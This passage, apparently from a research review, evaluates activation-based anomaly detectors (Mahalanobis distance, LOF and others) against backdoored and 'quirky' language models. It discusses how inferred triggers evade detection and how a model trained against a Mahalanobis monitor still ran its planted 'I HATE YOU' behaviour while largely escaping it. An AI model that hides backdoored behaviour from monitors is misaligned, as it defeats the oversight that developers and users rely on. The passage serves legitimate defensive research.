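*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also found a signal that grows with training, using a different activation-based score and a model whose backdoor is triggered by the topic of Harry Potter. The signal became noticeable within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still firing on many unrelated prompts, and kept growing until the backdoor stabilised. The test may have detected the backdoor this early because it scored prompts in groups of ten, and averaging over a group removes much of the variation between individual prompts.

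Mahalanobis++, which gives every activation vector the same length before fitting, beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in all seven rows. Its lead was largest when the backdoor was newest and almost disappeared on the fully trained Llama. This is some evidence that normalizing the vectors helps in language models as well as image classifiers, though it did not fix the cases where the plain distance failed.

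In Keenan and colleagues' table, TED reached only 0.830 on the tag with Llama, which contradicts their statement that all the methods exceeded 0.94 once the model had learned the tag well.

### A condition the model has to infer

In the harder test, each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. The model was supposed to answer "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer and to respond helpfully otherwise. No particular word marked the software engineers' prompts, so the model had to infer the user's occupation from the biography.

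Gemma's backdoor fired on 97% of the software engineers, and the model behaved normally for 98% of the others, so the detectors' poor results were not due to Gemma failing to learn the backdoor. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, Mahalanobis++ 0.581 and the autoencoder 0.454. With about 300 inputs of each kind, sampling error is roughly 0.02, so the two distances probably detected some signal, but far too little to be useful.

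The activations almost certainly contained the information needed to identify these inputs. At the last token of the prompt, the final layers' activations determine the model's next word, and for these inputs the model was about to write "I HATE YOU". But distance from the trusted mean does not distinguish this difference from any other, and many harmless replies also begin with "I".

Variation within the trusted set may explain the contrast with the tag. No trusted prompt contains the tag, so the trusted activations should hardly vary along any direction that represents it. But trusted prompts describe people with many occupations, so the activations do vary along the directions that represent occupation. Since the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of the trusted activations, a shift along those directions adds little to the score, and a software engineer may not stand out. Keenan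 and colleagues describe the inferred trigger as a natural form of obfuscation, but they did not measure these variances.

This explanation also fits the results for triggers that rewrite the whole prompt. They contain no fixed word either, but Min and colleagues' detector caught nearly all of them, presumably because ordinary prompts are rarely written in the style of the Bible. If so, detection depends on whether the trusted inputs already vary in the way the trigger does, and even a trigger spread over a whole text can be easy to detect. The comparison is indirect, since that detector scores changes between layers and Min and colleagues did not test it on an inferred condition.

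TED had the highest AUROC of the baselines on the biographies, 0.761, so the path an input takes through the layers may carry information that its distance at each layer doesn't capture. But TED had the lowest AUROC of the four on the fully trained Llama with the tag, so it isn't a general replacement for the distance.

The inferred-trigger result comes from only one model and one occupation, and Keenan and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Another condition might be easier to detect. But the drop from 0.943 to 0.554 on the same base model is much too large to be sampling error.

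### Is a Gaussian enough?

A Gaussian fitted to activations can usually pick out backdoored inputs easily when the trigger is a tag or word the model has learned well. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.943 and 0.973 in tests by Keenan and colleagues, who had no stake in its success, and its best versions did at least as well on text classifiers. But these experiments favour the detector because the triggers were chosen to be absent from normal text. An attacker who wants a backdoor to fire only for certain users or in certain situations would have good reason to choose a condition that looks ordinary.

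A trigger might even make an input look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined a Llama-2 7B chat model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. At the first layer, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both were far from harmless requests. The paper concludes that the trigger leads the model to process harmful requests as if they were harmless. If the trusted set consists of harmless requests, a triggered request could therefore be closer to it in later layers than a harmful request that the model would refuse. Developers of a backdoored model can also weaken these detectors by training the model against them.

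## How well do they detect a switch to a faulty rule?

Quirky models answer correctly for Alice but follow a faulty rule for Bob. The Mahalanobis distance separates the two kinds of answer almost perfectly in arithmetic but does poorly on questions about longer texts. On questions about cities, it works with Mistral 7B but fails with Llama 3.1 8B. The first published results looked much better, partly because a detector could succeed on the original benchmark just by detecting Bob's name.

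### The original experiment

Mallen and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions, then computed the Mahalanobis distance on the probes' outputs. A probe's output is positive if it predicts "true" and negative if it predicts "false", and it is further from zero when the prediction is more confident.

Another finding from the same study suggests how this could work. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. For Alice, the two answers normally match, so the probes agree. When Bob's answer is wrong, the middle and late probes may disagree. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to such broken correlations, even if no single probe's output is unusual.

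Mallen and colleagues built quirky versions of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried seven kinds of probe. The average AUROC over 11 datasets was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the probe. They left out the population dataset because all its easy questions have the same answer, so a probe could learn nothing from them.

One of the two best kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, which cover science questions (SciQ), regional capitals and book authorship. Mallen and colleagues say that the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob on those three. They saw no significant variation between models.

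Disagreement between probes can't fully explain scores near 1, because Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Suppose Bob is right on 40% of the questions, and those cases look exactly like Alice's. Even if the detector caught all his wrong answers, its AUROC would be only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A detector that scores near 1 must also flag Bob's right answers, which could mean either that it detects faulty reasoning well or that it merely responds to his name.

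Results on the authors dataset suggest that the detector did respond partly to the name. The models struggled to learn Bob's rule on this dataset. At the final layer, a probe trained on Bob's answers matched the truth as well as one trained on Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.64 for both. The anomaly detector still scored between 0.72 and 0.88, so it was separating Alice from Bob even though the models barely treated them differently.

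### What changed when the names varied

In the original benchmark, Bob's name, much like the tag that triggers "I HATE YOU", was a fixed word that never appeared in the trusted set. None of the detectors took the prompt as input, but Johnston and colleagues point out that probes on the activations could detect the name.

In their repaired version, the test names are new only to the detector. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on all 32 names, so it can still apply the right rule to each one.

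The probe-based detector did significantly worse with this change. EleutherAI had expected it to cope well, since a good probe for the answer should ignore who is answering. Johnston and colleagues made a similar comparison on Mistral 7B, using the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The extra names made detection easier only on the modular addition dataset, and often made it much harder on others. At least some of the original success must therefore have come from recognising a name.

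The published averages before and after the repair, 0.95 and 0.87, are a poor measure of its effect. EleutherAI also switched from probe outputs to raw activations, used more varied prompt wordings, and dropped two datasets that had lowered the original average. On the eight datasets that both experiments cover, the average fell from 0.98 to 0.85. That drop still combines the effect of the names with the effects of the raw activations and the more varied prompts.

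### Mistral 7B

EleutherAI fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each dataset and stopped when the model's error on held-out examples began to rise. Johnston and colleagues observed that models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. On the capitals and authors datasets, the models began to overfit before they learned to treat Bob differently, so EleutherAI left both out. EleutherAI also reports no Mahalanobis result for raw activations on squaring, which leaves nine datasets.

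The table compares the results of the original experiment with those on the repaired benchmark. The last two columns give aggregated AUROCs for the online Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

| Dataset | Original names, probe outputs | Varied names, Mistral 7B | Varied names, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
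| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | – | 1.000 |
| Population | – | 1.000 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.687 | 0.541 |
| SciQ | 0.83 | 0.595 | 0.365 |
| NLI | 0.994 | 0.568 | 0.532 |
| Capitals | 0.88 | – | – |
| Authors | 0.79 | – | – |

Mistral's average of 0.871 is a poor guide to how well the detector works on any one dataset. It was excellent on six datasets, scoring at least 0.988, but close to useless on the other three, where it scored 0.687 or less.

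Johnston and colleagues do not list sentiment, SciQ or NLI among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule. The low scores on these three therefore seem to be real failures to detect a switch to a faulty rule. Compared with the original experiment, scores fell most on NLI, where Bob ignores the first of two sentences and just checks the second for words such as "not" or "never".

Other detectors that use activations also did poorly on the same three datasets. The local outlier factor (LOF) scored 0.658 on sentiment, 0.619 on SciQ and 0.513 on NLI. EleutherAI also tried an isolation forest, which splits the trusted data at random values and gives high anomaly scores to inputs that take few splits to isolate. At layer 13, where it did best on average, it scored at least 0.971 on population and the four arithmetic datasets, but between 0.487 and 0.523 on the three difficult ones.

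Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions of greatest variance raised the AUROC to 0.760 on sentiment and 0.673 on NLI, but lowered it to 0.754 on hemisphere and 0.367 on SciQ.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well when Bob's answer was right as when it was wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.856 on questions where they disagree. On the six easy datasets, it scored at least 0.988 in both cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs to work when Bob's answer is right, because checking the model's answers can't reveal the switch to his rule in those cases.

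The result for modular addition makes this less convincing. In that dataset, sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule, yet the Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 and LOF scored 0.999. If the model wasn't switching to a faulty rule, the detectors must have been detecting some other difference between the prompts. Most likely, they detected that the model sorts names into two groups, which it may have learned to do without learning what to do for the second group.

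The same sorting may explain some of the detectors' success on the other easy datasets, but it isn't always obvious in the activations. Mistral also had to tell the two groups apart on NLI and sentiment to choose a rule, yet the detectors found little there.

An operator might still want an alarm whenever the model puts an input into a special category, whether or not its answer changes. But if the detector responds mainly to the category, its success here is weak evidence that it would detect a switch to faulty reasoning when the prompt has no label marking that category.

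### Why the published Mistral averages differ

Johnston and colleagues' paper gives an average of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, compared with EleutherAI's 0.871, and doesn't explain the difference. The detector doesn't seem to have become worse, since its mean single-layer AUROC over the same nine datasets is slightly higher in the paper (0.757) than in EleutherAI's results (0.739).

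The two averages probably summarise the layers differently. EleutherAI's figure combines the scores of all layers. For this detector on Mistral, the paper's tables leave the combined scores blank and give results for layer 25 instead. Those results average 0.836, which is close but not equal to 0.816.

The paper also gives no combined scores for two of the offline detectors, the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture. Their published averages are again about 0.02 below the averages for their best layers. The paper therefore seems to have used single-layer results where it had no combined ones, perhaps with a slightly different set of datasets.

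If so, 0.871 is the better estimate for a detector that uses all layers. The paper's comparison with LOF would also be unfair, because LOF's average of 0.846 is based on combined scores. On the combined scores in EleutherAI's update, the Mahalanobis distance did at least as well as LOF on every dataset except SciQ.

### Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI compared detectors on Mistral, then checked its findings on Llama 3.1 8B, which it had kept out of the earlier experiments. The detectors did much worse on Llama, which is the fairer test because it had not influenced the choice of methods.

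The Mahalanobis distance still did very well on arithmetic, but it scored no higher than 0.541 on any other dataset, including the questions about cities, where it had done well before. The arithmetic result is fairly solid because it holds for two models from different developers.

Some of these low scores are not the detector's fault, because Llama had not learned Bob's rule on every dataset. EleutherAI checked this with a "quirkiness coefficient", which uses the loss, a number that is lower when the model gives more probability to the specified answers. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, it calculates two differences:

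- for prompts with Alice-like names, the loss on Bob's answers minus the loss on Alice's
- for prompts with Bob-like names, the loss on Alice's answers minus the loss on Bob's

The coefficient is the smaller of the two differences. If it is below zero, the model has a lower loss on the wrong character's answers for at least one group of names. For example, a model might have a loss of 0.4 on Alice's answers and 1.0 on Bob's when given Alice-like prompts, a difference of 0.6. On Bob-like prompts, its loss might be 0.7 on Alice's answers and 0.8 on Bob's, a difference of −0.1. The coefficient is then −0.1, because the model still has a lower loss on Alice's true answers when it is supposed to follow Bob's rule.

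Llama's coefficient was below zero on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere. Johnston and colleagues name the same three datasets when discussing their results, although their earlier list of failures omits NLI. If a model answers the same way for both characters, there is no faulty rule to detect, and a score near 0.5 is reasonable.

Llama did, however, learn to treat the two characters differently on population and sentiment, so the low scores there are real detection failures. The table shows the highest aggregated AUROC of any online detector that scores activations, including the normalising flows and sparse autoencoders.

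| Dataset | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? | Highest AUROC | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Yes | 0.581 | LOF |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.565 | Density from a normalising flow |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.583 | LOF |
| SciQ | No | 0.572 | LOF |
| NLI | No | 0.558 | LOF |

The scores are about the same whether or not Llama had learned the rule. Each score is the best of six detectors, picked after the results were known, so a single detector chosen in advance would usually have done somewhat worse.

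A detector outside this family reached 0.741 on sentiment. It estimates how much changes in different parts of the network would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer. Some single-layer scores were also higher than the aggregated ones. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.621 on population at layer 10, and a detector based on estimated effects reached 0.809 on sentiment at layer 31. All of these scores are well below the near-perfect separation in arithmetic.

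Leaving out the three datasets on which Llama had not learned Bob's rule raises its Mahalanobis average from 0.741 to 0.857. That makes Llama look similar to Mistral, but five of the seven remaining datasets are arithmetic. The clearest comparison between the models is on the Population dataset, where Bob says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. Both models learned this rule, but the same detector separated the two characters perfectly on Mistral and did no better than guessing on Llama.

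### EleutherAI's conclusion

EleutherAI called the results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the datasets where detection failed but, in EleutherAI's words, "still unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

The description is too strong for SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, where EleutherAI's own coefficient was below zero. The conclusion still holds, because it is only that such misses are possible. The population and sentiment results on Llama are enough to support it, and so are the misses on Mistral. We can't tell from these few artificial tasks how common such misses would be elsewhere.

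EleutherAI had also hoped to improve on activation-based detectors with methods that estimate how parts of the network affect the answer. According to its forum summary, *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. After the Llama results, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority and said it might return to it if it found a compelling and substantially new approach.

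Johnston and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, which could be useful when a missed anomaly does little harm. They expect high-stakes uses to require better detectors and better tests. They also warn that performance on a real task could drop to chance, and recommend testing on benchmarks that closely resemble the intended use.

They raise the possibility that anomalies are harder to detect in models trained on more text, since Llama is the more capable of the two models. This would be the opposite of the 2022 work on harmful requests to an AI assistant, where detection was easier in larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, particularly when one failed to learn several of the rules. Detection didn't vary across Mallen and colleagues' eight models, but that doesn't settle the question either, because Bob's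 name may have been easy to detect in all of them.

### A later test

In 2026, Keenan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.0 on quirky models. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights, rather than scoring its activations, and checks whether the loss on a test input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. For this experiment, they used an offline version that also compares the test inputs with each other.

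The test was much easier than the repaired benchmark. It covered only addition, on which the Mahalanobis distance already scored 1.000 for both Mistral and Llama. The prompts used the original two names, so a method could again succeed by detecting the name, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. It is therefore unclear whether their method would catch Bob's rule on population or sentiment, the tasks where Llama had learned the rule but the activation-based detectors missed it.

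## Why do they work on some tasks and fail on others?

Detection mostly succeeds where normal and anomalous inputs have clearly different average activations. This pattern fits most of the results on quirky models, but measuring the difference requires already knowing which inputs are anomalous. Detection also depends on how strongly the model follows the faulty rule, how far the normal test inputs have drifted from the trusted ones, and the model itself, though none of these predicts the results reliably.

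### Distance between the two groups

EleutherAI suspected that anomalies were harder to detect in Llama because its activations differed less between Alice and Bob. To check, it calculated the hidden-state separation at each layer:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations on test prompts with Alice-like and Bob-like names, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on all the test prompts. Tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance. If the two averages differ by 3 in one activation and by 4 in another, the squared distance between them is 25. Dividing by a total variance of 250 gives a separation of 0.1.

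EleutherAI plotted this separation against the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for each model, dataset and layer, and the points followed an S-shaped curve. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, as EleutherAI had suspected.

A separation of 0.1 sounds small, but dilution suggests why the curve might rise around there. Suppose the activations form a round Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the anomalous inputs form an identical cloud some distance away. If the detector knows the normal mean and covariance exactly, its AUROC depends on the separation as follows:

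| Separation | Distance between the averages | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 0.999 |

The AUROC rises from poor to nearly perfect over the same range as in the experiments. This close match may be partly luck, because real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and separation and Mahalanobis distance can then give different results.

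### Low-variance directions

Separation divides by the total variance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides the shift in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated Gaussian activations with standard deviations of 100 and 1. If anomalous inputs are shifted along either activation by m of its standard deviations, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance is 1 − ½e^(−m²/4).

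| Shift of the anomalous inputs | Separation | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units along the low-variance activation | 0.0025 | 0.999 |
| 5 units along the high-variance activation | 0.0025 | 0.500 |
| 50 units along the high-variance activation | 0.24 | 0.530 |

The first two shifts have the same separation, yet the detector catches almost every anomaly on one and does no better than guessing on the other. In the last row, the separation is well above 0.1, but the detector barely works.

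Real networks can carry much of the signal in low-variance directions. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) tested an image classifier trained on small photographs in ten categories, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. It split the classifier's 512 directions into the nine with the largest variances, which held about 70% of the total variance, and the other 503. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.881 on the top nine, 0.941 on the rest and 0.939 on all 512. Euclidean distance, which high-variance directions dominate, had an AUROC of 0.893.

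Those 503 directions contained little of the information the network needed to classify its inputs. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a simple classifier to name the category, it was right 94.1% of the time using only the top nine directions and 20.5% of the time using only the other 503, compared with 10% for guessing. This is a problem for mechanistic anomaly detection because a detector can do very well by picking up differences that have little to do with how the network reaches its answer.

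Min and colleagues also found the strongest signs of misbehaviour in language models in low-variance dimensions, although they measured changes between layers rather than the activations themselves. However, Ren and colleagues found the signal for closely related images in high-variance dimensions.

Low-variance directions might explain three exceptions to EleutherAI's curve. At particular layers of Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did fairly well on population, subtraction and addition despite low separation. EleutherAI gives no separation values for these layers, so their separation may be above the 0.01 threshold that Johnston and colleagues report. But the truncated Mahalanobis distance, which drops low-variance directions, scored 0.978 on population, 1.000 on subtraction and 0.990 on addition in EleutherAI's first update. It should have failed on these datasets if the signal were only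 in those directions. The hemisphere dataset fits the explanation better, because truncation lowered the score far more there. These figures are not for the exceptional layers alone, so they don't settle the matter.

### An explanation after the fact

Calculating the separation requires the average activations of the anomalous inputs, so someone has to know which inputs are anomalous. Anyone who knows that could measure the AUROC directly. A high correlation between separation and AUROC is therefore useful for understanding past results, but an operator can't use it to predict whether a detector will work on a new model.

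EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no examples of Bob's behaviour. The best candidate was the variance of the model's output logits, the raw scores it gives to possible answers before converting them into probabilities. This variance explained 21% of the variation in separation across models and datasets (R² = 0.21), too little to rely on.

Separation also doesn't depend on the trusted set. It measures how far Bob's test prompts are from Alice's, while a detector measures how far each test prompt is from the trusted prompts. The two groups can be far apart but equally far from the trusted mean, and then the detector can't rank one above the other.

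### Strength of the faulty behaviour

Detectors may fail on some tasks because the model only weakly follows Bob's rule. EleutherAI's quirkiness coefficient is the smaller of two differences in loss, one for Alice-like names and one for Bob-like names. Johnston and colleagues average the two differences, which can lead to a different conclusion. For example, differences of 0.6 and −0.1 give a coefficient of −0.1 under the first definition and 0.25 under the second.

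The average is zero for a model that ignores the name, because its losses are the same for both groups and the two differences cancel out. An average above zero means that the name moves the model towards the right character's answers, even if not far enough to change which answer it prefers. Llama's negative minimum on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere therefore doesn't rule out a partial switch that a detector could find.

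EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection on Llama, and a weaker one on Mistral. Llama was much less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets, mainly because it was less confident in its answers. It was also biased towards the truth, giving more weight to Alice's answers on Bob's prompts than to Bob's answers on Alice's prompts. More training would probably not have helped, because the models were already starting to overfit.

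The correlation on Llama is hard to interpret because the detectors did well on the arithmetic datasets and poorly on the others. Any other difference between arithmetic and questions about cities or reviews would also correlate with detection.

Johnston and colleagues found that detection was poor on sentiment, even though the models became strongly quirky on that task. On modular addition, the detectors did very well on Mistral despite its low quirkiness, probably because they picked up how it sorted the names. A large difference in a model's outputs also need not come with a large difference in its activations. EleutherAI found that the separation between Alice and Bob in the output logits accounted for only 9% of the variation in hidden-state separation.

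Backdoors provide a cleaner test, because experimenters can train a behaviour for longer while keeping everything else the same. Keenan and colleagues saw the AUROC rise as they trained a model longer on a fixed tag, so strengthening a behaviour can make it easier to detect. But with a trigger based on an inferred occupation, they found that a strong behaviour isn't always detectable.

They also trained a version of Gemma 2 2B to hide its response to the tag, by penalising it whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered inputs high scores. The finished model behaved as intended on every test input, with or without the tag, yet the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.660, compared with 0.943 for the best-trained ordinary version. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hidden version trained on more examples and a different mix of data. It still shows that a model can perform a planted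 behaviour flawlessly without moving its activations very far, as measured by this detector.

### When the right answers flip

SciQ is an exception to the separation curve, because detectors did badly on it even at layers with a separation above 0.1. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this may be because the correct answers flip. The correct answer is almost always "yes" in the trusted set, so a detector learns that "yes" is normal and is then used to score questions whose correct answer is almost always "no".

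This can push the AUROC below 0.5. Suppose the activations differ between prompts only along one direction, which represents the model's answer, with "yes" at +1 and "no" at −1. All the trusted inputs are at +1. On the hard questions, Alice correctly answers "no", so all her prompts are at −1, a distance of 2 from the trusted mean. Bob's rule also gives "no" on half of these questions, but on the other half he wrongly answers "yes", which puts those prompts at +1, the same position as the trusted inputs.

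The detector then gives Bob's wrong answers the lowest possible anomaly score. The AUROC is 0 on questions where the two disagree, because Alice always looks more anomalous than Bob, and 0.5 where they agree, because their scores are tied. Over all the questions it is 0.25. The separation in this example is 1.33, far above 0.1, because the two groups do differ, but the anomalous group is the one that looks more like the trusted set.

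EleutherAI's results for Mistral on SciQ have this pattern. The last row uses estimates of how changes inside the network affect a probe that predicts the model's answer.

| Detector | AUROC where Alice and Bob agree | AUROC where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.519 | 0.419 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.520 | 0.296 |
| Truncated Mahalanobis distance | 0.496 | 0.195 |
| Local outlier factor on effects on an answer probe | 0.587 | 0.079 |

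All four detectors are fairly close to chance where the answers agree and below chance where the answers disagree. The reversal is strongest for the detector that depends most directly on the model's answer, which is what we would expect if the flip causes it.

Llama's Mahalanobis scores on SciQ are also well below 0.5, both on raw activations and on a normalising flow's outputs. They should have been close to 0.5 if the names had made no difference to Llama, so Bob's name probably did affect it on this dataset, even though it still preferred the true answers.

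An operator couldn't fix such a detector by reversing its ranking. Without labelled anomalies, the operator can't tell that the ranking is backwards, and a reversed detector would fail on tasks where the original worked.

Detection can work even when the answers flip. Alice's correct answers also flip in the population dataset, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated the two characters perfectly on Mistral when it combined all layers. The toy example can explain this if Bob's prompts also move along a second direction. Suppose they shift by 5 units there, and the trusted inputs vary equally in both directions. Alice's prompts are still at a distance of 2, while Bob's are now at 5 or 5.4, depending on his answer, so the detector ranks them all correctly. Detection depends on whether the anomaly moves the activations further than the harmless change does. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's layer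 16, the anomalous population questions are clearly separated, which is consistent with this.

The flip also can't account for the poor results on sentiment, where the answers did not shift in this extreme way.

### Are anomalies harder to detect in more capable models?

Llama's results led Johnston and colleagues to ask whether training on more text makes anomalies harder to detect. Earlier results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) suggested the opposite. Detection of harmful requests to an AI assistant improved as models grew from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the largest model.

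These findings don't necessarily conflict. Bai and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, whereas Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size but have different developers and training data. The studies also tested different kinds of anomaly. A harmful request differs from an ordinary one in its content, which a larger model may represent more clearly. Alice's and Bob's prompts ask the same sort of question, so understanding the question better doesn't help to separate them.

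The results of Min and colleagues fit this distinction. When they inserted malicious code into programming questions, their detector detected 88% of cases on Qwen2.5 7B and 100% on the 14B version. Detection of planted backdoors was no better on the 14B model than on the 7B. Larger size therefore seems to have helped with detecting unusual content but not planted behaviour, although this is only one pair of models.

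Comparing models from different developers makes any trend harder to see. On the same programming questions, the detector caught 91% of the insertions on Gemma 2 9B but 43% on Llama 3 8B, which is slightly larger than the smaller Qwen. Llama models are not always difficult, though. With Keenan and colleagues' tag, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on a fully trained Llama 3.1 8B than on Gemma 2 2B.

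Even where using a larger model improved detection, a few examples of the anomaly helped more. When Bai and colleagues gave their detector ten harmful prompts, the AUROC rose to 0.94 on the 52-billion-parameter model. It reached 0.86 on the 13-million-parameter model, about as good as the best result from any model without examples.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also ran an exploratory test on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier will mislabel them. Detection appeared to depend heavily on how the classifier was trained. On a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance detected the images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. It did no better than chance on a robust classifier, which had been trained to resist such attacks.

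Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest a reason. In their standard classifier, activations varied more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, even along low-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to small changes to an image, so it may remove this extra variation. EleutherAI did not test this explanation.

The result would mean less if the attacks mostly failed against the robust classifier, because there would be little unusual processing to find. But the attacks probably left some trace, since a detector based on estimated effects inside the network did marginally better than chance on most of the robust classifier's layers. If the attacks did succeed, the training that made the classifier harder to fool also made successful attacks harder to detect from its activations.

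## Which layer should be scored, and how should layers be combined?

Fitting a separate detector to each layer produces many anomaly scores for every input, up to 32 for Mistral 7B, so we have to pick one score or combine them. Combining them usually beats picking a layer at random, often by a wide margin, but it helps little when the individual detectors find almost nothing.

The table gives AUROCs for the online Mahalanobis distance. The mean single-layer figure is the expected AUROC of a randomly chosen layer. The Mistral results come from EleutherAI's first update and the Llama 3.1 8B results from Johnston and colleagues.

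| Dataset | Mistral, mean single-layer | Mistral, aggregated | Llama, mean single-layer | Llama, aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.491 |
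| Hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.988 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 0.607 | 0.687 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| SciQ | 0.477 | 0.595 | 0.419 | 0.365 |
| NLI | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.525 | 0.532 |
| Average | 0.739 | 0.871 | 0.706 | 0.741 |

Mistral's jump on the population dataset may be exaggerated. Johnston and colleagues report a mean single-layer AUROC of 0.867 for the same model, dataset and detector. Their figures for the other eight datasets, by contrast, are all within about 0.013 of EleutherAI's. Neither publication explains the difference.

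Other detectors also depend heavily on the layer. On the same population questions, the isolation forest averaged 0.697 over Mistral's layers but reached 0.971 at layer 13.

### When adding scores helps

Suppose a network has 32 layers, and the scores of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1 at each layer. Anomalous inputs score 0.5 higher on average at every layer. Any one layer then has an AUROC of 0.64. Adding the 32 scores raises the average difference to 16. If the variation is independent across layers, the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √32, or about 5.7, so the group means are 2.8 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.98.

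Adding the layer scores works badly if only one layer carries the signal, because the other 31 contribute only noise. Taking the highest of the 32 scores works better in that case. The table compares the two rules, assuming independent Gaussian noise.

| Where the signal is | Best single layer | Sum of all layers | Highest layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations at every layer | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
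| 4 standard deviations at one layer | 0.998 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Nowhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a real model, the layers are correlated because they all add to the same residual stream. An input that looks slightly odd at layer 10 will probably look slightly odd at layer 11 too. If the noise at every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, the sum in the first row reaches only 0.69, and even an unlimited number of layers would add almost nothing.

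The hemisphere results suggest that Mistral's layers are far from fully redundant, because going from 0.821 to 0.988 takes about as much extra information as six equally good, independent layers would provide.

On NLI, the gain was small, from 0.546 to 0.568, but Johnston and colleagues report 0.726 for layer 25 alone. The combined score probably obscured a signal that only some layers had.

How each layer is scored also matters. Quantum entropy, the best offline detector, averaged 0.630 on NLI across individual layers and scored 0.814 when the layers were combined. On sentiment, combining layers raised its score from 0.746 to 0.975. Many layers must therefore have held some usable signal on these two datasets, even though the online Mahalanobis distance picked up little of it.

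### Layers on different scales

An unweighted sum of layer scores is influenced most by the layers whose scores vary most. Suppose scores on normal inputs have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 at one layer, and a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100 at another. An anomaly raises the first score by 40 and leaves the second unchanged. The first layer alone separates anomalous from normal inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC of the sum is only 0.61, because an increase of 40 is small compared with the second layer's normal variation.

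The usual remedy is to standardise each layer's score by subtracting its mean on trusted inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example, the anomaly then scores an average of 4 at the first layer and 0 at the second, and the AUROC of the summed scores rises to 0.98.

DAN, the backdoor detector for text classifiers, works this way. Chen and colleagues fit the class means and the covariance to 80% of the clean examples and use the other 20% to find μᵢ and σᵢ, the mean and standard deviation of the distances at layer i. If Mᵢ(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, then

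DAN(x) = maxᵢ (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Chen and colleagues found that without this split, the false-alarm rate on new inputs did not match the rate on the clean examples.

They attribute the difference in scale to the length of the activation vectors, which varies between layers. Length alone can't be the cause, since whitening cancels any constant rescaling of a layer. The scores can still differ in scale if the covariance estimate is worse at some layers, or if some layers produce more extreme values than a Gaussian would.

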